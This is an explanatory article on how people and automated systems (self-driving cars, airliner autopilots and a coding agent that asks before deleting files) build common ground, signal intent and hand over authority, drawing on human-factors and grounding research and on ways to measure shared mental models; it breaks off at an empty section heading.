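# Common ground and shared mental models between people and machines: how machine intent, action and requests to transfer authority become predictable

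## What a person and a machine need to know about each other

Autopilots, automated cars, robots and software agents can work for minutes or hours without new instructions. A person working with one has to predict what it will do and when it will stop and ask for a decision. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, were examining this problem in airliner cockpits by the 1980s, and most of their vocabulary also applies to cars and software.

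### Two requests

A driver sits in slow traffic on a German motorway. The car steers, brakes and monitors the road while she reads her email on the centre screen. Then the traffic speeds up beyond the system's limit, the screen goes dark, and a chime signals her to take the wheel. This is a takeover request. SAE International's *automated driving*, an early summary of the industry's terms, calls it a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notice that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for such systems, requires the car to suspend any display that the driver is using for other activities as soon as it issues the request. According to the copy of the text at MarkLines, an automotive data service, the system must also be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond, and the driver can override it at any time.

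In the second case, a programmer has told a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent is a language-model agent, a system built on a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. It edits files for twenty minutes, then stops and shows an approval request, asking for permission to delete a folder of unused test data.

Both messages are authority requests, where authority is the right to make a decision or exercise control at a given moment. The car has authority over the steering and gives it back to the driver, whereas the agent has no authority over deletions and asks the programmer for it. If the programmer is at lunch and doesn't reply, the folder stays where it is and the work waits, but if the driver is asleep, the car keeps moving.

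The car in the example operates at Level 3 of the six-level scale in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to monitor the road throughout and be ready to take control at any time. The driver cannot count on the car to request this, so she has to notice trouble herself. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set limits of road, speed, weather or area, and the driver may look away but has to respond when the system asks her to take over. The carmakers' own summary, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation*, calls this duty to respond an "expectation", and Level 3 depends on the driver meeting it.

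Few people have received a Level 3 takeover request on a public road. Almost all assisted-driving systems on sale are Level 2, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), and Mercedes-Benz, the only company to have offered Level 3 in the United States, has halted its programme there. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported that BMW was dropping Level 3 from its revised 7 Series and forecast that Mercedes would do the same with two of its models. Until recently these Level 3 systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, and they regularly switched themselves off. Ford, General Motors and Honda still plan to sell eyes-off systems, so takeover requests still matter, but the evidence about them comes mostly from simulators.

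### What each side brings to the moment

How well the driver copes with the chime depends a good deal on what she knew before it sounded. She has a mental model of the system, a working idea that she uses to explain and predict its behaviour. For example, she may know that it runs in slow motorway traffic and hands back control when the traffic clears. She also needs situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US scientific advisory body, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. The committee treats mental models as fairly stable and awareness as something people must keep updating. Even if the driver's mental model is excellent, her awareness has been getting more out of date since she opened her email.

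A programmer asks an agent to "tidy up", meaning the files that nobody opens any more, but the agent marks a folder as unused because no other file in the project refers to it. The two lack common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint task share and take each other to share. People close such gaps by grounding, which means exchanging signals to establish that each has understood the other well enough for their current purpose.

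Pilots have also wrongly assumed common ground with an aircraft. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes some who typed a new target into the flight computer but did not activate a mode that would pursue it. They were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. With a human colleague, stating the target would have been enough.

A team has a shared mental model when its members' models of the task and of one another agree well enough for each member to anticipate the others. The National Academies committee expected the models of people and AI systems to differ, because the two take in information through different sensors and interpret it differently.

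A few more terms describe the machine's side. Predictability is how accurately a partner can foresee what the other will do next. Legibility, which is narrower, is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a goal from an action still under way, as when a car eases towards the edge of its lane well before an exit. Directability is how far one party can change what the other is doing during the task. A programmer who can tell the agent to archive the folder has more of it than one who can only click yes or no. A transparency display is any interface element that shows a machine's state, intent, reasons, expected outcome or uncertainty, such as a cockpit mode indicator or the line of text under a deletion request that explains the deletion.

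### Three questions from the flight deck

The most quoted account of what people want to learn from such displays comes from aviation. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports opinions and experiences collected over three years from Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was unusually automated for its time. Sarter and Woods credit Wiener with observing that pilots on such a flight deck most often ask, "what is it doing? why is it doing that? what will it do next?"

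The questions correspond to three kinds of information: the machine's state (what it is doing), its rationale (why it is doing that) and its intent (what it will do next). "Intent" here means only the course of action the machine is set to follow and does not imply an inner life. For the coding agent, the state might be a list of the files it has changed so far, the rationale might be its grounds for marking the folder as unused, and the intent might be the deletion and any steps after it.

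The flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along a programmed route, shows how unevenly a real interface can serve the three. Small labels on one instrument name the active modes, and a map display draws the route ahead, so pilots can read the state and much of the intent. But in 25 of the reports that Sarter and Woods gathered from Boeing 737-300 crews, pilots complained that they could not see how the computer worked out its descent path, and that they therefore sometimes failed to anticipate or understand what the aircraft did.

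A person can know a machine's current state without knowing its intent. An aircraft's flight management system changes modes by itself when it reaches a target or has to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so a mode label that is correct now may be out of date a few seconds later. When Sarter and Woods tested twenty airline pilots in a simulated flight, only five knew when to expect the indication that go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, had become available. A rationale is useful partly because a person who knows why the machine changed mode once has some chance of foreseeing the next change, even in circumstances that no display was designed for.

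Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode? Answering it requires a history of mode changes, which few displays of the time kept. Flight Safety Foundation guidance tells pilots to be able to say at any time what they told the aircraft to do and whether it is doing it. This is good discipline, but it helps less with a machine that also changes its behaviour without an instruction from anyone.

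### What a person can foresee about a request

The three questions concern the machine's conduct, but a request to transfer authority also raises the question of who decides. The National Academies committee describes the level of automation as the amount of control or authority that people grant to a system for a given task, and notes that the level can change during the task. Sometimes it changes without a request. For example, the ground-collision system in US Air Force fighters takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit terrain.

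Authority and responsibility are easy to confuse, but different parties often hold them. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers advanced Level 2 cars, the driver remains responsible even while the system steers (EUR-Lex). SAE International likewise says that a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". According to a commentary in the trade magazine FlightGlobal, pilots learned to delegate functional authority to the automation, but still felt executive responsibility and were confident that they could get the authority back on demand. The commentary considers that confidence a failure of the past two decades of automation.

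A person may foresee some aspects of a machine's request to transfer authority but not others. Four aspects are separated here: the timing of the request, its cause, its form, and who holds which authority afterwards. This is a working division for sorting the evidence in the sections that follow, and it does not come from the literature.

A person needs to know when control will change hands. A driver whose system works only on motorways can see on the map where the motorway ends, but a sensor fault comes without warning. It also matters who starts the change. The National Academies committee distinguishes adaptive automation, where the system changes its own level of automation, from adaptable automation, where the person changes it, and reports the view that adaptable automation lets people anticipate changes and prepare for them. The few comparisons have mostly favoured adaptable automation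 on workload, performance and preference, but a person can be too busy to make the change.

The cause of a request is the condition that triggers it. If the coding agent has to ask before every deletion, the programmer can foresee that a clean-up job will produce requests, though not when. But if the agent asks only when its internal estimate of risk passes a threshold, he may be unable to say why it asked about this folder and not the last one.

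The form of a request covers how it reaches the person and what it contains. A chime and a dark screen together are hard to mistake for a navigation prompt if the driver has encountered the combination before. In software, one request might show the exact command and another a one-sentence summary of it. A programmer who expects the exact command may read the summary too quickly.

Finally, the person and the machine need to know who controls what after a handover or an approval, which is probably the easiest thing to overlook. It may be unclear whether a driver has taken back only the steering or the speed as well, or whether a yes to one deletion covers the next ten. In the simulated flight, Sarter and Woods had the pilots abort a takeoff. 65 per cent of them did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust, so they left it engaged when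 they needed full manual control. Some of these pilots described the settings correctly in the debriefing, so they had a sound mental model but had not applied it during the aborted takeoff.

### Predictable or reliable, trust or reliance

A machine can reliably do what its designers built it to do and still be unpredictable, because it does not do what its user expects. The 757 was reliable but, for many pilots, unpredictable. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, judges that the equipment works "as advertised" with high reliability. Yet in survey figures that Sarter and Woods reproduce, about 55 per cent of 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them.

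One of the 737 reports shows how a system can be reliable but unpredictable. Air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level at the point where the display had shown the descent would begin. By the time the pilots worked out why, its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path. By the pilots' account, nothing had broken. The computer was still using the planned cruise altitude, which everyone on board had forgotten about. A system can also be unreliable but predictable, like a lane-keeping system that drops out on the same bend every morning.

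Trust should likewise be distinguished from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will do its part, while reliance is the behaviour of leaving that part to the machine. Wiener found that 757 crews were highly enthusiastic about the aircraft but had reservations about safety. They kept flying it because the airline decides which aircraft a pilot flies. Heavy reliance is therefore poor evidence of trust. The National Academies committee notes that people may also rely heavily on automation because competing tasks pull their attention away from it. A programmer with a deadline may approve a deletion without reading it, while trusting the agent no more than he did the week before. Designers usually say they want calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand, but they cannot tell from a count of approvals whether they have achieved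 it.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers everything a person and a machine need to know about each other, so the evidence comes in several kinds. Theory, much of it from the study of conversation, describes what the person and the machine must do to coordinate, but it cannot show how often a given machine falls short. Mathematical decision models calculate when a machine should act, ask or hand over control. They rely on assumptions about how much harm interruptions and mistakes do, and their results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

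Controlled experiments can show that a display or a warning changed what people did, because the experimenter varied only that, but they are less realistic. Woods argues in his overview of the field that simple test situations can leave out parts of the problem solving that matter in practice, and that participants need real knowledge of the work, which is why he and Sarter put airline pilots in their simulator. Records of deployed systems come from real use and show how often drivers took over or users pressed approve, in far more cases than a laboratory could study, but they usually don't record what the person expected at the time.

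To learn what people expect of a machine, researchers have to ask them, and ratings alone reveal little. Sarter and Woods pointed out that earlier surveys of pilots' opinions did not show how pilots and automation interact or exactly where the difficulties lie, so they asked pilots to describe particular surprises. Of the 887 pilots who were sent the questionnaire, 135 replied, and those who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to do so. Accident and incident reports reconstruct a single sequence of events in more detail than any other source. But investigators examine only events that are serious enough, so the reports cannot be used to count the crews who met the same surprise and recovered without telling anyone.

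## The theory of common ground, from conversation to work with machines

Much of the theory of common ground rests on recordings of ordinary conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares talking to playing a piano duet. The players have to agree on the piece (coordination of content) and keep time with each other (coordination of process). They need a great deal of common ground to begin, and they have to update it moment by moment as they play.

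### Presentation, acceptance and evidence

In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that his first sentence had not yet succeeded in asking her anything, because she had not understood it. They divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance, assuming that if the listener gives strong enough evidence, he can believe that she understands it. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives that evidence, assuming that the speaker will believe she understands once he registers it.

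B may have failed to notice that A spoke, noticed without hearing the words, heard the words without understanding them, or understood. The woman had apparently understood the first part of the question but heard the end without understanding it, so she asked only about the end.

Clark and Brennan think people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, whereas many accounts of language assume that speakers take understanding for granted unless they see signs of trouble. The most obvious kind of positive evidence is an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod, when the listener could have questioned what she heard. A relevant next turn also counts, since an answer shows how the listener understood the question. The most basic kind is continued attention. If the listener turns away or looks puzzled, the speaker has reason to think she is no longer following.

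How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on their purpose. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that the partners mutually believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time, because a number that is nearly right is useless. Partners can also set different criteria. A father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine may keep checking long after the boy thinks he has understood.

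People also try to save effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that partners minimise their combined effort, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Earlier theories had expected speakers to produce sentences that listeners would understand at once. One speaker, trying to pick out an abstract figure, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising voice at the end. He wasn't sure the description would do, and asking took less effort than searching for a perfect one.

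### The coding agent's request, step by step

Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applied this account to software. In her example, a man called Don copies two reports to "public", which he believes is a directory. No such directory exists, so the computer writes the first report to a file named "public" and then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal, so the computer reports no error. Only Don could spot the mistake, but all he sees is a prompt for his next command.

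To give users better evidence, Brennan and Eric Hulteen extended the listener's four states to eight for a computer: not attending, attending, receiving, recognising, interpreting, intending, acting and reporting. "Intending" means only that the system has matched the user's words to a command but has not yet carried it out.

The same steps apply to the coding agent from the earlier example. The programmer presents an instruction to tidy up the project and remove what is not in use. If the agent replies "OK", he learns that it received the words. If it starts editing files, he learns that it has matched the instruction to some set of actions, but not that its test for an unused file differs from his. If the agent states its test before it acts, he can correct it in one line. Otherwise he may not discover the mismatch until the approval request arrives twenty minutes later.

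That request reverses the roles, and the programmer now has to accept what the agent presents. A bare "yes" is poor evidence that he has understood it. Brennan warns that confirmation catches a mistake only if the user compares the message with his goal instead of answering automatically. "Yes, but keep the January samples" is much better evidence, because it shows he knows what is in the folder. The agent should then report what it deleted and kept, so he can check that it understood the exception.

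Brennan also proposed that a system should report the first step it cannot complete and ask for confirmation before carrying out a risky command. A telephone system that misrecognizes "read" as "delete" should therefore check before it deletes any email. The system may stop repeating harmless commands while recognition is going well, but should start again after errors. Users can therefore expect a question before any destructive action, but the amount of other feedback changes with the history of the conversation.

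### How the channel changes the cost

Clark and Brennan name eight properties of a medium that affect grounding. Face-to-face talk has six: the partners share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as they are produced, can send and receive at once, and keep their turns in sequence. Email has only the other two, which let the reader review a message and the sender revise it before sending.

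Each property a medium lacks makes some way of grounding harder. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the costs of starting an exchange, delays, imprecise timing, changes of speaker, pointing things out, mistakes and repairs. People accept more of one cost to reduce another. A letter writer drafts carefully because a misunderstanding would take days to repair. A speaker on the telephone says something rough and then corrects it, because a long silence would mislead the listener.

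Clark and Brennan's argument extends to machines that hand over control, though they did not study them. A takeover request comes while the car is moving, so delay is risky, and the driver can't replay a chime. The request has to be short, and she has to understand it mostly from what she learned beforehand. An approval request can stay on the screen for hours, but the programmer then has to make an effort to remember what it was about. When changing speakers takes more effort, people try to do more in each turn. Similarly, it makes sense for an agent that waits half a day for every reply to put ten deletions into one request, but a single misunderstanding can then affect all ten.

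### "I know that you know that I know"

If an acceptance is also presented to a partner, it seems to need an acceptance of its own, which needs another, and so on. Clark and Brennan avoid this regress by pointing out that some evidence of understanding needs no separate presentation. For example, a listener can show acceptance by going on to the next relevant thing. This explains why conversations end, but it does not make either partner completely certain of what the other knows.

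Two computer scientists worked out how far such certainty can go. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write $E\varphi$ for "everyone in the group knows the fact $\varphi$". $E^2\varphi$ then means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards. Common knowledge, $C\varphi$, requires every level:

$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

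The higher levels can matter in practice, as an old puzzle shows. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both already knew that at least one was muddy, but Alice could not be sure that Bob knew, because if her own forehead was clean, he could see no mud. After the announcement, Bob would know at once that he was muddy if he saw no mud on Alice. So when he cannot answer the first question, Alice can conclude that she is muddy. Telling each child privately, without the other noticing, would not have helped.

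Common knowledge is much harder to reach by sending messages. In the coordinated-attack problem, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured. General A sends "attack at dawn", but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. Now B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that.

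A short proof shows that more messages never solve the problem. With no messages delivered, B knows nothing of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are not enough, but that *k* + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must then attack whether or not it arrives. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

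*Common knowledge revisited* presents Halpern and Moses's generalisation of this result as two theorems. The first is that under any correct protocol, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. The second is that where delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them, so a correct protocol guarantees that neither general ever attacks. A driver and a car would be in the same position if each required certainty that both would switch roles at the same instant. The car could sound a chime, the driver could grip the wheel and the car could sound a second tone, but however many signals they exchanged, none would provide that certainty.

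The explanation in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* is that two things combine to cause the difficulty: common knowledge is unattainable in some settings, and this kind of coordination requires it. The second can usually be relaxed. Suppose that General A decides to attack regardless and sends three messengers, each with a 1 per cent chance of capture, and that B attacks if any of them arrives. If the captures are independent, A attacks alone one time in a million. The generals still lack common knowledge, but each has very good grounds for expecting the other. (If all three messengers have to cross the same guarded bridge, the figure is much worse.)

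Timing can be relaxed too. Halpern and Moses describe weaker states of knowledge that are enough when partners need to act only eventually, or within a fixed time of each other. Many real systems can attain these states. For example, a car can keep steering until it detects the driver's hands on the wheel, so control overlaps briefly instead of switching at an exact moment.

People in ordinary conversation also manage without a guarantee that they understand each other. Clark and Schaefer note in *Contributing to Discourse* that participants' assumptions differ, though usually not drastically. The grounding criterion requires only enough mutual belief for the purpose, so people decide how much risk of misunderstanding they can accept. This fits well with the logical account, in which no guarantee is possible.

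### The Basic Compact and the handover

Conversation is a limited model for work, which may involve plans, leaders and exact timing. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues therefore also looked at relay races, driving in traffic and football coaching in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). They call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on each other. Two researchers who each write half a paper and paste the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly.

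Joint activity requires what they call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work at coordinating. Each party gives up some short-term goals, helps to repair common ground when it fails, and tells the others before dropping out. Their example is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated short cuts. Suppose a third person made the arrangement and Bob is unsure that Alice agreed to it. When she turns down side streets, he may decide that she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him.

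A takeover request fulfils the last of these duties, because the car announces that it is about to stop driving. At Level 2, the driver cannot count on any request, so the compact is one-sided. She has to watch for the moment the system stops driving, because it is not required to announce it.

Klein and colleagues identify three requirements for parties working within a compact. Each party must be able to predict the others reasonably well, including how long their actions will take, and must be predictable in return. The parties must also be able to redirect one another as conditions change, and they need enough common ground to do both. Common ground lets a relay runner shout "stick" instead of giving a full explanation. It includes what the parties knew at the start, what has happened since, and the current state of the work. A programmer back from lunch may know the project well and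 see the open file but not know what the agent edited in the last twenty minutes.

Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a continuing process of checking and repair, and as never perfect. They do not want everyone to know the same things, because people with different roles can catch each other's errors.

Their account of handovers borrows from the psychologist Herbert Clark's later work. Coordination happens in phases, each with an entry, a body and an exit. Both parties need evidence that a phase is over, just as someone who presses a lift button wants to see it light up. In a relay race, the waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, so the entry to the handover begins well before the baton changes hands. A driver who is reading her email when a chime gives her ten seconds to take over has much less chance to prepare.

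Clark also describes a ladder of four steps in receiving a message: attending to it, perceiving its contents, understanding it and acting on it. Success at a higher step is normally evidence of success at the lower ones. For example, a driver who takes the wheel after a chime presumably heard it. But she may have grabbed the wheel in alarm without understanding why the car was handing back control, so a grip sensor's reading is weaker evidence of understanding than the ladder suggests.

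### The challenges that concern intent and handover

Much the same group of researchers also drew up ten challenges for making automated systems into "team players". Several of these develop the Basic Compact. A machine should be able to signal that it can't carry on, make its state and upcoming actions obvious, and interpret its partner's signals. It should also keep the effort of coordination low, which is in tension with the other requirements because every signal takes someone's time.

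Making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable. People readily hand tasks to a simple mechanism whose workings they can see, but they are more reluctant to trust one that changes. They may also be less willing to adapt to an agent that is adapting to them. For example, a coding agent might learn which deletions a programmer always approves and stop asking about them. The programmer is interrupted less often but can no longer predict which deletions the agent will ask about.

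The paper argues that adaptation makes an agent less predictable but doesn't measure the effect, and its account of human teams points to an exception. Teams also adapt by setting precedents as they work, and a precedent that everyone has seen makes the next action easier to predict. Adaptation probably reduces predictability most when the partner can't see it happen. The agent could make its adaptation visible by announcing that it will stop asking about temporary files and letting the programmer refuse.

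Another remedy is directability, which lets people set explicit limits on what an agent may do, called policies, and change them during the work without rewriting the agent's code. For example, the policy "Never delete anything outside the build folder without asking" makes the agent's requests for permission to delete things outside that folder predictable, even if the rest of its behaviour is not.

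Attention is harder to manage. Some autopilots give the crew no sign that they are compensating for trouble until they near their limits, so the crew may take over late and unprepared. Designers usually respond with an alarm that sounds when some measurement crosses a threshold. According to the paper, a fixed threshold takes no account of circumstances, so in practice the alarm tends to come too early, which interrupts the partner too often, or too late, which leaves the partner too little time to prepare.

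Suppose a lane-keeping system alerts the driver when it uses 80 per cent of its steering force. On a straight, empty road in a gusty wind, the alert may sound needlessly every few minutes. Before a sharp bend, 60 per cent may already be too much. A lower threshold produces more alerts on the straight road, and a higher one leaves less time before the bend. The authors would prefer a machine to signal that it is having difficulty, or nearing its limit, before it fails. They admit that this takes judgement about the situation and the partner, and they offer no method for it.

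### From principles to design requirements

Engineers can't build "be a good teammate" directly, so *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) reduced the principles to three properties that a team of people and robots should support: observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of the other's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability and directability have roughly the meanings given earlier, but they apply in both directions. A robot should also consider the person's likely actions, and it may direct the person with a suggestion or a timely warning.

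Johnson and colleagues match observability, predictability and directability to the challenges. Observability includes revealing intentions and interpreting signals, predictability draws on prior agreements and adequate models of the partner, and directability extends to negotiation over goals. For simplicity, they knowingly treat legibility as part of predictability, which loses a distinction that matters for robots whose movements people have to read. They do not deal directly with the effort coordination takes, but they warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and ask designers to provide only as much of each property as the work needs.

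How much common ground is enough depends on who relies on whom. Johnson and colleagues call a dependency hard if the work cannot proceed without help, and soft if help would only make it faster or more reliable. Their method starts with a table in which the designer breaks the job into tasks, lists the abilities each task requires, and uses colours to rate how well each party could perform the task or support another party in performing it. In one of their examples, a robot usually recognises a coffee mug, but not always. A person could make recognition more reliable, so this is a soft dependency. A designer could conclude that the person needs to see the camera image and the robot's guess, know when its confidence is likely to be low, and have a way to correct the label.

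The same reasoning applies to requests to transfer authority. Johnson and colleagues built on an earlier system by Terrence Fong, in which a robot sent its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?" If the operator did not answer in time, the robot made the decision itself. The operator of such a system has to be able to predict both the question and what the robot will do if it gets no answer. It might drive on, whereas the coding agent did not delete anything without an answer.

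The evidence for the method comes largely from its developers, who used it in contests for disaster-response robots run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, they judge the table effective at exposing gaps in common ground between their humanoid robot and its operator. This suggests that engineers can use the method, but a contest cannot separate its effect from the team's skill or the robot's quality. Johnson and colleagues also draw support from a field study in which scientists worked with a remote robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands and lacked the context to sort out problems, which was a failure of observability.

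### Can a machine share common ground?

Charles Billings and David Woods, both specialists in cockpit automation, argued that people and machines differ inherently in their competence at coordination, and that this asymmetry will always make human–machine teams hard to design. If they are right, "common ground" with a machine is a misleading metaphor, because the person does nearly all the grounding. Brennan similarly reserves "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and speaks of "shared context" with computers.

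Don's overwritten file illustrates the asymmetry. A human assistant would probably have asked why he wanted both reports in one file. The computer had no representation of his purpose, so it could not flag the second command as odd, and Don alone had to detect the misunderstanding. People also tend to predict a partner's actions by imagining what they would do themselves, which often fails with machines.

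Some of the evidence for the objection is old. Brennan's examples include a library database that asked users to "please select command mode" and then rejected a request phrased as a polite sentence. Language-model agents handle such sentences easily, but how well they ground what they have understood needs to be tested experimentally. Their fluency could make the asymmetry harder to notice, since a user who gets a natural reply may credit the agent with knowledge it lacks.

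On an operational view, coordination requires compatible action but doesn't require the parties to be alike inside. Halpern and Moses make this idea precise. In their model, a processor "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every situation the processor cannot tell apart from the present one. This definition requires no awareness, so it applies to a car's computer. They add that parties can safely treat something as common knowledge, even when it strictly isn't, if nothing they will ever encounter contradicts the assumption. If a driver and a car both proceed as though the driver controls the steering, and no later event conflicts with that, the handover has worked.

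That condition covers everything the parties will encounter, so compatible action up to now does not satisfy it. For example, the Boeing 737 crew left the old cruise altitude in the flight computer, but their actions and the computer's remained compatible until the point where the descent should have begun. An observer who judged by their coordination up to then would have concluded that the crew and the computer shared an understanding.

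The operational reply is therefore strongest for routine transfers, where designers can list the possible misunderstandings and provide a signal for each. Billings and Woods are more convincing about misunderstandings that nobody foresaw, because someone has to notice that two reasonable courses of action rest on different assumptions. People often do this for each other. With a machine, the person usually has to do it alone, and she can do it only if the display shows something she can compare with her own understanding. In the 737, the display would have needed to show the cruise altitude the computer was using next to the aircraft's actual altitude.

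## Shared mental models and how they are measured

The Boeing 737 crew had forgotten about the old cruise altitude well before the aircraft did anything that could remind them of it. An observer might have discovered this in time by asking them, but not just by watching them. Psychologists who study human teams ask each member to describe how the parts of a job fit together, and then compare the descriptions.

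### Models of the task and of the team

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse introduced the idea of shared mental models in a 1993 chapter on how expert teams make decisions. Cannon-Bowers and Salas had noticed that the best teams often coordinated without needing to speak. They attributed this to compatible knowledge, which lets each member act before anyone asks and means the team has done most of its grounding beforehand.

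According to the chapter, each team member can hold up to four models, which *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) describes in its review of the field. The task model covers procedures and their possible outcomes, and the equipment model covers how the technical systems work. The team model covers what teammates are like, including their habits and beliefs, and the team interaction model covers roles and patterns of communication. Later researchers often reduce the four to one model of the task and one of the team, and the National Academies committee similarly distinguishes taskwork from teamwork. The driver of an automated car can't separate the two so neatly, because the car is both her equipment and her partner. If she knows that its cameras work badly in low sun, she knows something about the equipment and also when to expect a takeover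 request.

Team members' knowledge can be compatible without being identical. Andrews and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect any one member to have an accurate model of a whole complex task. A surgeon doesn't need to know how to calculate an anaesthetic dose, but she and the anaesthetist have to expect the same order of events. Transactive memory researchers extend this idea by studying teams whose members know different things and know whom to ask.

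### From ratings to a score

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. The psychologist Donald Norman distinguished the user's model of a system from the researcher's model of the user's model, and studies can report only the second. The questions researchers ask also shape the answers. Andrews and colleagues point out that asking how fast a car can accelerate suggests that acceleration matters.

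The most common methods measure how team members think concepts relate to one another. In one version, the researcher analyses the task and picks the important concepts, then each member independently rates how closely each pair is related. With $n$ concepts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four concepts need six ratings and twenty need 190. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) notes that such methods are least practical in disaster response, military and medical work, where researchers expect shared models to matter.

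The simplest way to compare two members' completed ratings is to correlate them pair by pair, which the network software UCINET can do. Another program, Pathfinder, first turns each set of ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts connects them more closely. An index called C then measures how much the two networks overlap.

Other researchers use agree–disagree questionnaires and calculate how much the members' answers vary. This is much quicker, but it records people's beliefs without showing how they organise them. Two programmers might strongly agree that the nightly build and the test data both matter, even though only one of them knows that the build depends on the data.

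These indices all measure similarity. To measure accuracy, researchers compare each member's model with a reference. In a 2010 conceptual analysis summarised by Andrews and colleagues, Jonker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reference: a theoretically ideal model, which may be hard to derive, and a trained expert's model.

The two measures are connected. Suppose a test has a set of questions with one correct answer each. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the proportions that two members answer correctly, and $S$ the proportion on which they give the same answer. They must agree wherever both are right, so

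$$S \ge A_1 + A_2 - 1.$$

If two people each answer 90 per cent of the questions correctly, they agree on at least 80 per cent of them. High agreement does not show that they are accurate, because they could give the same wrong answer to every question.

### Close agreement on a mistake

Suppose the programmer and the coding agent from the earlier example both rate how closely related four concepts are, all of which bear on deleting the folder of test data. "No references" means that no other file mentions the folder, and the "nightly build" is a job that assembles and tests the software every night. An engineer who wrote the build supplies the reference ratings. She knows that the build works out the folder's name as it runs, so it fails without the folder even though no other file mentions it. The ratings are invented and run from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (very closely related).

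| Pair of concepts | Programmer | Agent | Engineer (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references – test data | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| No references – nightly build | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| No references – safe to delete | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Test data – nightly build | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Test data – safe to delete | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Nightly build – safe to delete | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The programmer's ratings correlate with the agent's at 0.95. The engineer's ratings correlate negatively with both, at −0.84 with the programmer's and −0.77 with the agent's. A cruder comparison, which counts any rating of 5 or more as a link, gives a similar result. The programmer and the agent have the same three links, none of which involves the nightly build, while the engineer has two links that both involve it.

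When the approval request arrives, the programmer has probably foreseen it. He understands it at once and approves it, and the build fails that night. The request was highly predictable, but the approval step gave no protection because he shared the agent's mistake. If his mental model had been closer to the engineer's, its similarity to the agent's would have been low. The request would then have surprised him, and he would have refused it. A low similarity score is therefore not always a fault in a team.

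Measuring the similarity of teammates' models is enough where any consistent convention will do, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. Where there is a right answer, Andrews and colleagues see good reason to measure accuracy as well. But some researchers leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared model, because it can be measured without comparing teammates with each other.

### The evidence from human teams

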